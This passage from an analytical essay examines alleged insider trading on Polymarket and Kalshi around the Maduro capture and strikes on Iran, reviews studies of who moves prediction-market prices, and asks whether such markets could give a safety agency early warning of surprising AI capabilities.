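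Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened with jury selection on 7 December 2026. His lawyers plan to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to limit that argument unless he can show that he knew of other such bets when he placed his own.

Most of the money was bet on Maduro leaving power by 31 January. The prices below come from Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

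| Eastern Time | Price of Yes | Known events |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the raid | 5–6¢ | Van Dyke allegedly buying |
| 2 January, just before 10 p.m. | 8.5¢ | His last bet, at 9:58 |
| 3 January, just before 1 a.m. | 12.5¢ | US had ordered its airliners out of Venezuelan airspace around midnight |
| 1:45 a.m. | about 50¢ | |
| Shortly after 2 a.m. | about 67¢ | |
| 4:10 a.m. | 36.5¢ | |
| About 4:20 a.m. | 95.5¢ | Trump announces the capture |

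An AP News report cited by Wealth Professional gives the time of the last bet, and Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) gives the time of the announcement.

The CFTC alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 shares of this contract and made over $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*. If so, he paid about 7 cents a share, and the price rose by about three cents while he was buying. Public news had moved the price much further, to 24.5 cents on 17 December, the day after Trump ordered a blockade of oil tankers linked to Venezuela.

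The insider in Kyle's model would have kept buying until the price had risen, on average, halfway to a dollar. Van Dyke allegedly stopped at about 8 cents, perhaps because he had no more money to risk or was afraid of attracting attention. The steep climb after 1 a.m. came too late for his trades to have caused it. The airspace order was public by then, so traders may have been reacting to the news.

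### The strike on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Mitts and Ofir report that in the hours before the attack, six new Polymarket wallets bought Yes shares on a US strike by that date, at prices as low as 10 cents, and made about $1.2 million in total. IBTimes UK's *Suspected Insiders Reportedly Made Nearly £780K Betting on a US Strike* gives a lower figure of $989,000 and credits the discovery to Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency records. In *Trading on Violence*, the economist Rajiv Sethi points out that one person may have owned all six wallets.

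The account that drew the most attention, Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Quartz reports that it staked $87,000. The account made about $553,000, which Michigan Public (2026) attributes to bets on both Iran and Khamenei.

Magamyman may not have been a newcomer. NDTV counts 88 Iran-related predictions from the account since October 2024 and dates some of its bets on the strike to weeks before the attack. If that is right, the 71 minutes can only refer to a particular contract. A person who bets on Iran 88 times will sometimes bet just before an attack. Rapaport's *Israeli police investigate Polymarket user who correctly predicted Iran strikes* reports that police nevertheless opened an investigation, and that the account had correctly predicted Israeli attacks on Iran before.

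Kalshi would have been a poor place for these bets. It verifies its traders' identities and refuses contracts that pay directly on war or assassination. Its contract on Khamenei leaving office settled at the last price before his death, while Polymarket's contract paid Yes holders in full. As Sethi notes, an insider could still profit under Kalshi's rule by buying early and pushing the price up, but would usually earn less.

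### Long shots that won too often

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, analysed 400,000 settled Polymarket markets for its report *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*. It defined long shots as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, and found that 14% of them won across the whole site, 25% won in political markets, and 52% won in markets on military and defence events. If every military long shot had cost the full 35 cents, a 52% success rate would have produced a profit of 49 cents per dollar staked.

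Some of the winners had bet on the US strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. In the hours before the strike, traders placed 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292 in total, on contracts for that day. Eight wallets made a combined $1.8 million. The operation used decoy bombers and stealth aircraft, and the researchers say the public had no sign of its timing. One user, 0xoracle, placed a last bet about an hour before the attack and turned almost $4,000 into winnings of more than $20,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*.

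The 52% figure counts bets, and many bets can be on the same event. Suppose 19 traders bet correctly on a single strike and 18 others each bet wrongly on a different quiet day. Then 51% of the bets would succeed, even though a strike occurred on only one of the 19 days. Long shots can also be cheap bets on No, which give no warning of an attack.

The timing evidence has a similar weakness. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of six two-hour windows. But a market can close some time after its event, so a few of the winning bets may have come from people who read the news quickly. Someone who bet on Maduro's departure at 12 cents just before 1 a.m., for example, could have been watching air traffic notices.

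In August 2026 the group described a type of wallet it calls an orca. Typically, someone opens an account, quickly places a winning long-shot bet in a niche market, cashes out and disappears. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the group found 556 of these wallets. 152 of them did especially well in military and defence markets, where they made $8 million and won 97.2% of the time on average. The win rate is less impressive than it looks because winning is part of how the group defines an orca. The group also says some of the wallets may just have been lucky.

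The screen also misses people. Van Dyke was not among the 152 because he built up his position more slowly.

### Could anyone have acted on the bets?

Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, so outsiders can watch them arrive, and some traders clearly do. Hours before the June 2025 strikes, one trader, an "orca", bet on US military action in Iran, and a bot and a large trader followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, quotes a warning that it would be "naive" to think foreign intelligence agencies are not watching too.

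When other traders copy a small insider bet, it becomes easier to see, because $300,000 of further buying moves a price more than the original bet did. But observers can also mistake the copiers for additional insiders.

The copycats needed much less certainty than a government or an airline would. A trader who buys at 20 cents makes money on average if the insider signal is right more than one time in five. The signal would have to be right far more often to justify an airline cancelling flights, or an army scattering its aircraft, after every suspicious bet.

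In the Maduro case, the soldier's bets were visible for a week before the raid. Fortune (2026) reports that the account had become the largest holder of Yes well before the news broke. But Tyson Brody, a researcher who watches for odd trades, noticed it only after the capture. On New Year's Eve, he would have seen a new account with a few thousand dollars on a contract that traders put at 5%. Similar contracts with deadlines of 30 November and 31 December had drawn about $40 million, and everyone who held Yes on them to the end lost. Nothing on the blockchain showed that the soldier knew more than other Yes buyers.

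The notice before the two strikes on Iran was much shorter, between about one hour and several hours. A warning that short could save people near a target if they trusted it. A safety agency with the same notice of a dangerous AI system could do little more than call the developer.

### What prices showed before 208 events

The cases so far were all chosen because somebody found the bets suspicious. Measuring how often prices give a warning requires starting from the events instead, including those that nobody seems to have bet on in advance. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) did this in *Whether Is Not When*, using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026.

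The researchers began with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that resolved Yes and could be settled by a single news report. They dropped events that were scheduled in advance and merged markets settled by the same event. An AI agent then searched the web twice for the first report of each event that met the contract's rules. A third search decided between conflicting answers, and the researchers discarded events whose dates remained doubtful. That left 208 unscheduled events, such as strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and meetings between leaders. For comparison, they used 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by five central banks.

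For each event, they followed the most heavily traded of the contracts that paid Yes and counted a price of at least 50 cents as a correct prediction. One day before the first report, traders had correctly predicted 109 of the 193 geopolitical events whose contracts were open, a recall of 56%. They had predicted all 51 central-bank decisions. A week before the first report, recall was 43% for geopolitical events and 98% for central-bank decisions. Recall for geopolitical events rose to 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before.

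The one-week figure leaves out 76 events whose main contract did not yet exist. Someone relying on the market would see these as misses, and counting them that way lowers recall a week ahead to about 27%.

In March 2025, Polymarket reported a much better figure, 90.4% accuracy a month before resolution. But high accuracy is easy to achieve when 74% of the site's yes/no markets resolve No.

Prices varied widely with the kind of event. The median price one day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for both the 49 military strikes and the 22 ceasefires. Diplomats have to arrange a meeting with the other side and often announce it, while a strike works better as a surprise.

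Fan and colleagues found no sign that more heavily traded contracts moved earlier, after allowing for the type of event and the deadline. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines a $269 million contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The price opened at 25 cents and was 33.5 cents just before the reported entry on 3 April, unchanged over the previous two hours. It then fell to almost nothing, apparently because traders doubted that a rescue operation would count, but the contract resolved Yes on 9 April. This is only one contract, but it shows that even with very heavy trading, a price can show no trace of a leak before an event and be wrong about the outcome afterwards.

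### Reading the Iran deadline ladder

When a contract on a military strike trades at 32 cents, traders may doubt that an attack will happen, or they may expect it after the deadline. Comparing contracts with different deadlines separates these two explanations. On 21 February 2026, a week before the attack on Iran, three of the contracts on a US strike traded as follows.

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Chance of a strike since the previous deadline |
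|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20¢ | 20% |
| 31 March | 63¢ | 43% |
| 31 December | 75¢ | 12% |

Traders put the chance of a strike at 75% by the end of the year and 20% by 28 February. So if a strike came by the end of the year, they gave it a 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%, chance of coming by 28 February. Someone who looked only at the February contract, priced at 20 cents, would have concluded that an attack was unlikely.

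The ladder also shows that traders had little idea which week the attack would come. If the risk is constant between deadlines, these prices imply about a 3.1% chance of a strike on each remaining day of February and 2.5% on each day of March. Traders evidently expected a strike before April, but they thought it only slightly more likely in the week of the attack than in each of the weeks after it.

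That day, 25 contracts on the strike were open. The 7 with deadlines before the attack were all priced below 50 cents and resolved No. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only 8 of them were priced above 50 cents, all with deadlines at the end of March or later.

The price history is even less encouraging. On 14 January the contract on a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, and no strike came. The contract for 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January but had fallen to 7 cents by the day before the attack. An outsider relying on these prices would have been alarmed in mid-January and calm on 27 February. The price had risen to 17 cents by the time of Magamyman's trade, so somebody was buying in the last day, but that was still far too low to suggest that an attack was an hour away.

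Other events followed the same pattern. One day before the event, contracts with a deadline within a day after it had a median price of 10 cents, compared with 78 cents for contracts with a deadline at least 90 days after it. Fan and colleagues also estimated a predicted date for 50 events by taking the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. No deadline qualified for 8 of them. For the other 42, the predicted date was a median of 18 days too late, and only 11 predictions were within three days of the event.

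### Whether and when

Fan and colleagues measured how much prices reveal about each half of the question. They score a forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Because 0.20 equals 0.75 × 0.27, the score of the February forecast splits into a sum:

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

The −0.4 is the score for whether a strike would happen, and the −1.9 is the score for when. To measure what prices added, the researchers compared each part with a forecast that lacks the relevant knowledge. For timing, that forecast keeps the market's 75% chance of a strike but spreads it over the rest of the year at a constant daily risk, which gives a strike by 28 February only a 3% chance. Prices on 21 February therefore carried useful information about the date, though they did not single out the week.

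Such days were not typical. The researchers scored each of 282 ladders on every day it had enough trading, which gave 12,573 daily forecasts. On average, prices added 0.25 bits about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so only about one eighth of the information concerned timing. One bit doubles the probability given to the actual outcome, so 0.25 bits multiplies it by about 1.19 and 0.04 bits by about 1.03.

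Days when traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance accounted for 96% of that eighth. When they gave it less than 20%, their prices predicted its date less accurately than assuming a constant daily risk would have. People who dismiss an event evidently don't think hard about its date, so prices reveal the least about the timing of the surprises that most need a warning.

Traders nevertheless win and lose a great deal of money on when events happen. Someone who bought the February contract at 20 cents on 21 February made 80 cents a share. By Fan and colleagues' method, about 7 cents of that came from being right that a strike would come, and 73 cents from being right that it would come by the end of the month. Across 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts, gains and losses from timing totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether events happened.

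The researchers estimate that 7.0% to 10.7% of accounts that had traded in at least ten ladders have real skill at timing. Of the accounts that looked skilled in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% also looked skilled in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the other accounts. The successful accounts are large, and they mostly post offers and wait for others to accept them, as market makers do. Someone who knew that bombs would fall in an hour would more likely accept whatever offers were available.

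Fan and colleagues tested whether watching these accounts would help an outsider predict if an event would happen within three days. They made predictions from current prices alone, then added the recent purchases of each group: new accounts, accounts skilled at timing, the largest 1% of accounts, and everyone else. Adding the purchases made the predictions slightly worse, and no variant of the test improved them by more than a trivial amount. Whatever these traders knew was either already reflected in the price or not visible in their group's total purchases.

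### Warnings within a week

To estimate the chance of an event within the next seven days, a reader can use the first contract with a deadline at least seven days away, or the whole ladder of contracts. Suppose that on 22 February only the three Iran contracts existed and their prices had not changed. Seven days ahead was 1 March, so the first method would use the 31 March contract, at 63 cents. Using the whole ladder gives about 22%, made up of a 20% chance by 28 February and a little more for the following day.

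The single contract would have produced an alarm, and the ladder would not. The alarm would have been right in this case, but an alarm like this would usually be wrong, because the 63-cent price also covers a strike in the last 30 days of March. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods on all 12,573 daily forecasts, of which 494 preceded an event within a week. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

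| | Single contract | Whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, with an alarm at 50% or more | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Precision, with an alarm at 50% or more | 24.1% | 44.5% |
| Correct alarms | about 215 | about 93 |
| False alarms | about 680 | about 115 |
| Precision when the threshold is set to catch half the cases | 21.1% | 26.5% |

At the 50% threshold, a newspaper deciding on a headline would prefer the ladder, while an agency that can easily check an alarm might prefer the single contract. But if the agency uses the ladder with a threshold below 50%, it can catch half the cases with about a quarter fewer false alarms than with the single contract (last row).

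Even so, about three in four alarms would be false. The alarms would still be useful where they are easy to check, since an alarm raised on a random day would be right only 3.9% of the time. Fan and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on features of the ladders, but it did no better than the simple reading.

### How insiders profit while prices warn late

The two bodies of evidence are consistent because insiders profit most when the market price is far from the eventual outcome. A trader who buys a contract at 17 cents and collects a dollar makes 83 cents, but she would have made only 10 cents if the price had already been 90 cents. Large insider profits are therefore a sign that the public price gave little warning when the insider bought.

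The insiders in these cases also bought too little or too late to correct the price. Van Dyke allegedly had weeks to trade but spent only about $34,000. The Iran wallets had more money but traded in the last hours, after planners had presumably settled the date. Recall rises in those hours, from 56% a day ahead to 78% a minute ahead. Informed buying may explain part of that rise, but so may reports that the search missed.

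The studies also examine different bets. The Collective selects large bets at long odds, in a category where insiders are likely. Fan and colleagues add up all purchases by new accounts, and most new accounts belong to people with no secrets, so a few informed bets would barely change the total. They did not test the narrower signal of a new account making a large long-shot bet on a military contract. That signal might give a better forecast than the price, and someone could test it with the same data by counting how many such bets were not followed by an operation. Mitts and Ofir's screen of the whole exchange does not settle this, because it selects trades partly by whether they made a profit.

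### Weak points in the study

The main weakness in Fan and colleagues' work is the dating of events. Two searches for the same event agreed to within five minutes only about half the time, so the figures for the last few hours before an event are rough. The figure for one day ahead is more reliable, because recall was 58% among events whose searches agreed within an hour, almost the same as the overall 56%.

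The 338 ladders in the data come from only 45 conflicts, so the margins of error are wide. The finding that prices contain any information about timing is shaky, because the improvement over assuming a constant daily risk could be zero. Even allowing for this uncertainty, prices are a poor guide to dates. The finding about whether events happen is much firmer.

The sample also includes only events that had a Polymarket contract by the time they were reported. Attacks that nobody had thought to list are not among the 208, so recall for all military surprises must be lower than 56%. This gap would be wider for AI, where suitable contracts are rarer.

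### Is a capability jump like a strike?

Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitics, so their figures apply to AI only by analogy. Prices could give excellent warning of capability jumps that resemble central-bank decisions, but they would probably miss most jumps that resemble military strikes.

Predicting AI releases can reasonably be compared, in some ways, to predicting a central bank's rate decisions. Traders predict rate decisions well because economic data are public, officials drop hints, and there are few possible outcomes. AI developers release new models every few months, outsiders can extrapolate trends in test scores, and companies often describe what is coming. For example, OpenAI announced Astra's mathematical results and warned about its hacking ability weeks before releasing it. A product launch also resembles a diplomatic meeting, since many people have to prepare it and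 the company wants publicity.

But a warning is needed only when a model turns out far more capable than outsiders could predict from the trend. In those cases, the developer resembles an army planning a secret attack. Few people know about the advance, they face penalties for talking, and a handful of executives decide when the secret ends. The executives can also postpone the announcement indefinitely, whereas an army cannot hide an attack for long once it has begun. A dangerous capability that the developer would rather not discuss fits this description best.

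Markets might give earlier warning of AI capabilities than of military raids. A soldier who bets on a raid knows the date, but a researcher who has just seen a surprising test result often knows only that the capability exists, not when the company will announce it. Prices are better at showing whether something will happen than when, and her knowledge is mostly about whether. She would do best to buy the contract with the latest deadline, because an earlier one could expire before the announcement. The price of that contract might then rise weeks before the news, instead of the price of the contract with the earliest deadline rising an hour before.

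But long-dated contracts also rise when the public becomes more optimistic about AI. The long-dated Iran contracts were high a week before the attack, but that probably reflected public threats and military preparations more than any leak. A researcher who bought a few thousand shares of a long-dated AI contract would be hard to distinguish from optimistic members of the public. She would also have to tie up her money for months, and she would lose it if her company stayed silent past the deadline.

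On balance, launches look more like scheduled events, and dangerous capabilities look more like strikes. An agency watching a ladder of deadlines for such a capability should therefore expect to miss many real cases, and it should not wait for prices on the near deadlines to move. A rise in prices on the distant deadlines would be a reason to ask the developer what it has found. The developer could also supply the date, which cannot be read from the prices.

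## Who moves prices on Polymarket and Kalshi

The military cases show that a few insiders can make a lot of money while the price barely moves, but they don't show who does move it. Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can follow each account from its first bet to its last. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, does this for 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram says that about 3% of accounts generate most of the movement toward the right price. It is harder to tell how many of those accounts belong to insiders.

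### Separating skill from luck

Total profit is a poor measure of skill, because one lucky bet can outweigh years of bad ones. Gómez-Cram and colleagues instead used a sign-randomization test, which *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes in detail. They keep an account's events, bet sizes, prices and times unchanged, but randomly choose whether the account bought or sold in each event. They do this 10,000 times and count how often the random choices earn at least as much as the real ones. If fewer than 5% do, they call the account a skilled winner.

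Reversing a bet turns a gain into an equal loss, so readers can work out simple cases by hand. Each of the four hypothetical accounts below has bet on ten events.

| Results | Total profit | Random versions that do at least as well | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine gains of $100, one loss of $100 | $800 | 1.1% | Skilled winner |
| Six gains of $100, four losses of $100 | $200 | 37.7% | Lucky winner |
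| One gain of $10,000, nine losses of $100 | $9,100 | 50% | Lucky winner |
| One gain of $100, nine losses of $100 | −$800 | 99.9% | Unskilled loser |

The third account made the most money, but its result depends on one bet, which someone guessing at random would have got right half the time.

In the real data, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, were skilled winners. Another 29% were lucky winners, which made money but had no proven skill, and nearly all the rest lost money. The skilled winners and a small number of market makers took a little over 30% of all gains, and the lucky winners took the other 69%.

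The 3.14% figure does not prove that anyone is skilled, since up to 5% of people who guess would also pass a test with a 5% cut-off. Results that persist across events are better evidence of skill. When the researchers randomly divided the events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set also looked skilled in the other. That compares with about 5% at most for people who guess and roughly 10% for mutual-fund managers.

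The 44% may still be too high, because a random division puts events from the same week into both sets. Someone who backed Republicans in many races in November 2024 could look skilled twice because of one national result. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found modest persistence in traders' performance from month to month. They say this may reflect sample selection rather than skill.

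### Is three per cent a crowd?

The skilled accounts' purchases predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Everyone else supplied most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate. Gómez-Cram concludes that the markets' accuracy comes from an informed minority rather than the wisdom of crowds.

For the exchange as a whole, it is fair to object that 54,477 accounts are still a crowd. Hayek's argument for markets requires only that people who know different things can all affect the price, not that everyone be well informed. The objection is weaker for a single contract, because skill in one subject rarely carries over to another. Someone who reads injury reports faster than other bettors has no advantage on an OpenAI launch. Sports and politics each account for over a third of the volume in the study, cryptocurrency accounts for almost a fifth, and technology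 shares the remaining tenth with several other subjects.

If 3.14% of traders were skilled in each market, that would be about 23 of the 721 people who bet on OpenAI's browser in July 2025 and about three of the 99 traders in the 2026 Olympiad contract. The true numbers may be higher, since skilled accounts trade often. Three people can correct a price only if they have money and know the answer.

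Skilled outsiders do very well when they have plenty of information to analyse. In a separate paper, Gómez-Cram and the same co-authors found that Polymarket prices correctly predicted 78% of company earnings results one day ahead, against 62% for Wall Street analysts. Companies also keep earnings secret until the announcement, but investors can study sales data, competitors and past results. Outsiders have far less public evidence from which to predict an unexpected AI capability.

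On Kalshi, too, the typical bettor seems to matter little. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the make-up of the exchange's traders was not reflected in its price for the presidential election. Among people with more than 100 trades, the money-weighted direction of bets did not differ significantly by party, sex or age. Most of that money came from traders who bet on both sides. But Kalshi's price closely followed prices on Polymarket, on the Betfair exchange and at bookmakers, so its traders may have copied a forecast made by others. Traders in obscure AI contracts can rarely do this, because few of those contracts have a busier version elsewhere.

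### The 1,950 suspected insiders

The skill test cannot distinguish traders who know secrets from traders who do research. Nechepurenko points out that a crypto analyst, a journalist with good contacts and an official with classified information could all count as skilled winners. The test also misses anyone who bets on one secret and then stops trading. Even an account that wins every bet needs at least five events to pass, because random choices would produce a perfect record on four events one time in 16. The researchers' main analysis requires ten events. It therefore classified three accounts that bet on Maduro's capture as lucky winners.

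Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a second screen to find such accounts. It selected accounts that opened within the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped once it resolved. They also had to have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The screen found 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of about $15,000. Their profits totaled about $29 million, or 0.2% of all the money traded.

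Luck alone could produce that many accounts. If 3,900 newcomers, only one account in 440, each staked $1,000 at even odds on one event and then stopped trading, about 1,950 of them would double their money and meet the screen's criteria. Nechepurenko gives other innocent explanations, such as bots built for a single event and traders who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy.

The screen flags the three Maduro accounts, and the profit of the largest matches the figure in the soldier's indictment to the dollar. However, the researchers used that case to motivate the screen, so flagging those accounts is not an independent check of it. The screen would miss the Google engineer's alleged bets, because that account was over a year old and had bets on 25 outcomes.

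Net buying by the suspected insiders predicted the next price change and, much more strongly, the final outcome. This is partly circular, because the screen selects only accounts that made money, and those accounts mostly bought the side that won. Heavier trading by these accounts did not significantly reduce the gap between the price and the outcome, so on average other traders' activity outweighed theirs.

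That average may hide large effects in a few contracts. crypto.news reports that the suspected insiders moved prices faster, but only in isolated events. A $40,000 bet is negligible in a presidential election market but could exceed all the money on offer in a small AI contract.

### What a 70% win rate proves

Mitts and Ofir looked for suspicious bets instead of skilled people. They examined each wallet's position in each market separately, because an insider may know about only one event. Their score combines five signals: the bet's size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the wallet's usual bets, its profit, how soon before the event it was placed, and how completely the wallet backed one side.

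Mitts and Ofir applied the score to more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, of which 69.9% won. They put the total anomalous profit at about $143 million, or roughly $680 a pair.

The win rate is hard to interpret because profit is one of the five signals used to flag bets. Suppose 1,000 people with no special knowledge each bet at even odds, and 500 win. A screen that ignored profit might flag 50 winners and 50 losers. If counting profit raises the number of flagged winners to 116 and leaves the losers at 50, the flagged bets have a win rate of 69.9%, even though none of the bettors had special knowledge. Coinlive reports that Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, similarly objected that the ranking of suspicious trades relies too heavily on profitability.

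Mitts and Ofir check whether luck could explain the win rate with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and records the win rates that chance produces. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled ones, which rules out that 210,718 bets picked at random would do so well. The win rate could still be high because the screen selected for profit. The test rules that out only if each shuffle repeats the whole screen, so that picking lucky winners raises the win rate in the shuffled data as much as in the real data.

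The 60 standard deviations are also weaker evidence than they seem. With 210,718 independent bets at even odds, one standard deviation of the win rate is only 0.11 percentage points, so 60 of them equal 6.5 points. Real bets are not independent, though. Everyone who bet on Donald Trump in 2024 won together, and treating those wins as separate events in the shuffle makes them look far less likely than they were.

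A shuffle can't separate insiders from good researchers either. Coinlive says most of the 20 most suspicious trades were bets on the 2024 election, with about $16 million in profits. No insider knew how tens of millions of people would vote. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says he counts traders who built detailed election models as informed, and calls the method "just a statistical screen".

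Mitts and Ofir regard $143 million as a lower bound because they left out sales and positions under $500, and because careful insiders keep their bets small. But the figure also includes profits from luck and good election models, so it is better read as a rough estimate of profits that look informed, an unknown share of which came from inside information. Akey and colleagues studied the most successful accounts closely and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

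Bet size is also a doubtful signal. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* summarises research in which the largest traders on Polymarket lost money to smaller ones, apparently because they were betting on their political convictions. A safety agency also could not use the whole score as a warning because, as Nechepurenko notes, a bet's profit is unknown until the market resolves.

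### How much of the move came before the news

Nechepurenko's information leakage score, the share of a contract's whole price move that came before the first public news, avoids the problem of judging accounts by looking only at the price. For the contract on US forces entering Iran, which rose from 25 cents to 33.5 before the news and paid a dollar, the score is

(33.5 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.11.

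So 11% of the move came before the news. If the calculation instead uses the price an hour before resolution, when traders wrongly expected No, the score is −0.33.

Researchers can seldom calculate the score reliably. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events and obtained scores for 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when Nechepurenko moved the time of the news slightly. Most of the markets were excluded because they were deadline contracts that resolved No, which left no event to assign a date to. Others opened so close to 0 or 100 cents that little uncertainty remained, or used words such as "strike" and "custody" that leave the decisive moment unclear. Even when an event had happened, a second search for its date agreed with the first only 57.8% of the time.

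The method does worst on the cases that prompted it, which are documented episodes of suspected insider trading. It could score only one of the 32 markets in those episodes, a market on US approval of Bitcoin funds. About 1% of that market's price move came before the news. Fourteen of the other markets had wording too ambiguous to classify.

The typical score was negative in each group of markets Nechepurenko compared, meaning that prices had drifted away from the eventual outcome before the news. Much of this drift is the normal decline in a deadline contract's price as time passes without the event. After he corrected for that decline, the typical score since 2024 was about zero for formal regulatory decisions but still −0.34 for military and corporate events. This is weak evidence because there were so few usable markets, but it doesn't suggest that leaks usually push prices toward the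 truth.

AI launches would also be awkward to score. Six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, The Verge reported the plan but got the date wrong. Treating that report as the first news would exclude all the suspected insider bets that followed it, while using the launch instead would count trades based on the report as evidence of a leak.

### Who pays the informed traders on Kalshi

Kalshi publishes which side of each trade accepted the other's offer, but not who the traders were. Bartlett and O'Hara used this data to study 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets. They compared contracts on one company or person, where a few people may know the answer, with broad contracts on subjects such as inflation, share indices and Bitcoin, where nobody does.

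Purchases moved prices about twice as far in the first group, after allowing for differences such as trading volume. Almost none of the movement later reversed, which is what one would expect if the purchases carried information. The researchers also used the final outcomes to separate trades that turned out right from those that turned out wrong. For contracts on one company or person, their averages imply that buying 1,000 contracts within five minutes would raise a 50-cent price to about 64 cents if the buyers were right, but only to about 51 cents if they were wrong.

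Informed traders move prices on Kalshi, but many of them have no inside information. Nearly half of the trading in this group was on what people would say in speeches, earnings calls and press conferences. When the speaker says a word that traders bet on, the price jumps and people who are listening buy. Their purchases count as informed, although the news is public by then.

In ordinary market-making theory, market makers who face more informed traders charge wider spreads or leave. On these contracts, the average gap between the bid-ask midpoint and the price a trader pays is about 3 cents. At a price of 50 cents, that gap covers market makers' losses to informed traders only if at most 6% of traders know the outcome. Yet market makers earn more on the contracts where they face more informed trading.

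| | One company or person | Broad subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that market makers win | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain on a win | 16.34¢ | 24.21¢ |
| Average loss on a loss | 23.13¢ | 26.59¢ |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91¢ | 0.82¢ |

In the first column, wins bring in 0.634 × 16.34, or 10.4 cents per contract, and losses cost 0.366 × 23.13, or 8.5 cents, which leaves a gain of 1.9 cents. Market makers lose more on a losing contract than they gain on a winning one, so they need a 58.6% win rate to break even. These figures leave out fees and assume that market makers hold their contracts until settlement, as they mostly appear to do.

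Market makers win so often because the people who accept their offers are too optimistic. These people bought Yes on 61% of contracts, while 67.5% settled No. If their choices were unrelated to the outcomes, market makers would win 53.8% of the time. Market makers win more often than that because people buy Yes most eagerly where it is overpriced. Contracts priced between 40 and 49 cents settled Yes only 37% of the time. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that Polymarket buyers of contracts at 30 cents or less also lose money on average, though that average includes bets on No as well as Yes.

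Optimistic buyers thus pay for the market makers' losses to insiders, so insiders still have offers to accept. A rival could try to profit from the optimism by selling only Yes. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that this would have earned more than twice as much in total, but with over three times the variation from market to market. The worst fifth of the results all came from contracts that settled Yes, including those where the buyers had inside information. The optimism has therefore persisted despite a huge increase in trading, and market makers' profit on these contracts has stayed between one and three cents.

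The subsidy can fail within a single contract. In January 2026, Kalshi traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. When an executive said "Warner Brothers", the price of Yes jumped, but traders who had read the rules realised that this did not count. They bought 210,000 No contracts during the interview, while others bought 71,000 Yes contracts, and market makers lost $85,407.

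### Would anyone make a market in an obscure AI contract?

Market makers do badly on the contracts that would warn of a capability jump, which are those that resolve Yes. Across all contracts about a single company or person, they made $6.25 million on those that resolved No and lost $1.66 million on those that resolved Yes. They can afford to sell to insiders who know an event will happen only because they sell to many more people who bet on events that never happen.

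Bartlett and O'Hara's sample contains 41 contracts on who would attend the Super Bowl and, by coincidence, 41 that they group under OpenAI governance.

| | Super Bowl attendance | OpenAI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number traded per market | 982,000 | 24,900 |
| Market makers' profit at 1.91¢ each | $18,800 | $475 |
| Insider purchase at 50¢ that would erase it | 37,500 contracts | 950 contracts |

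The profits in the table are rough estimates because they are based on the average for all contracts on one company or person. In the typical OpenAI contract, an insider could wipe out the market makers' entire profit by spending $475. She would earn the same amount, which is far too little to tempt the researcher with $2.4 million to lose.

Market makers don't need to profit on every contract, since they can spread their losses over thousands. But if they noticed that AI contracts regularly lost them money, they could avoid those and keep trading others, such as Super Bowl contracts. They can look for one-sided trading as a sign of likely losses. On contracts priced between 30 and 70 cents, Bartlett and O'Hara found that when recent trading had been extremely one-sided, market makers went from earning about $40 on each $500 traded to losing $12.

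A safety agency could also watch for one-sided buying, but about two in three of its alarms would be false. After the most one-sided buying of Yes, the contract settled Yes 35.9% of the time, compared with 22% after the most one-sided buying of No, so the direction of buying is informative.

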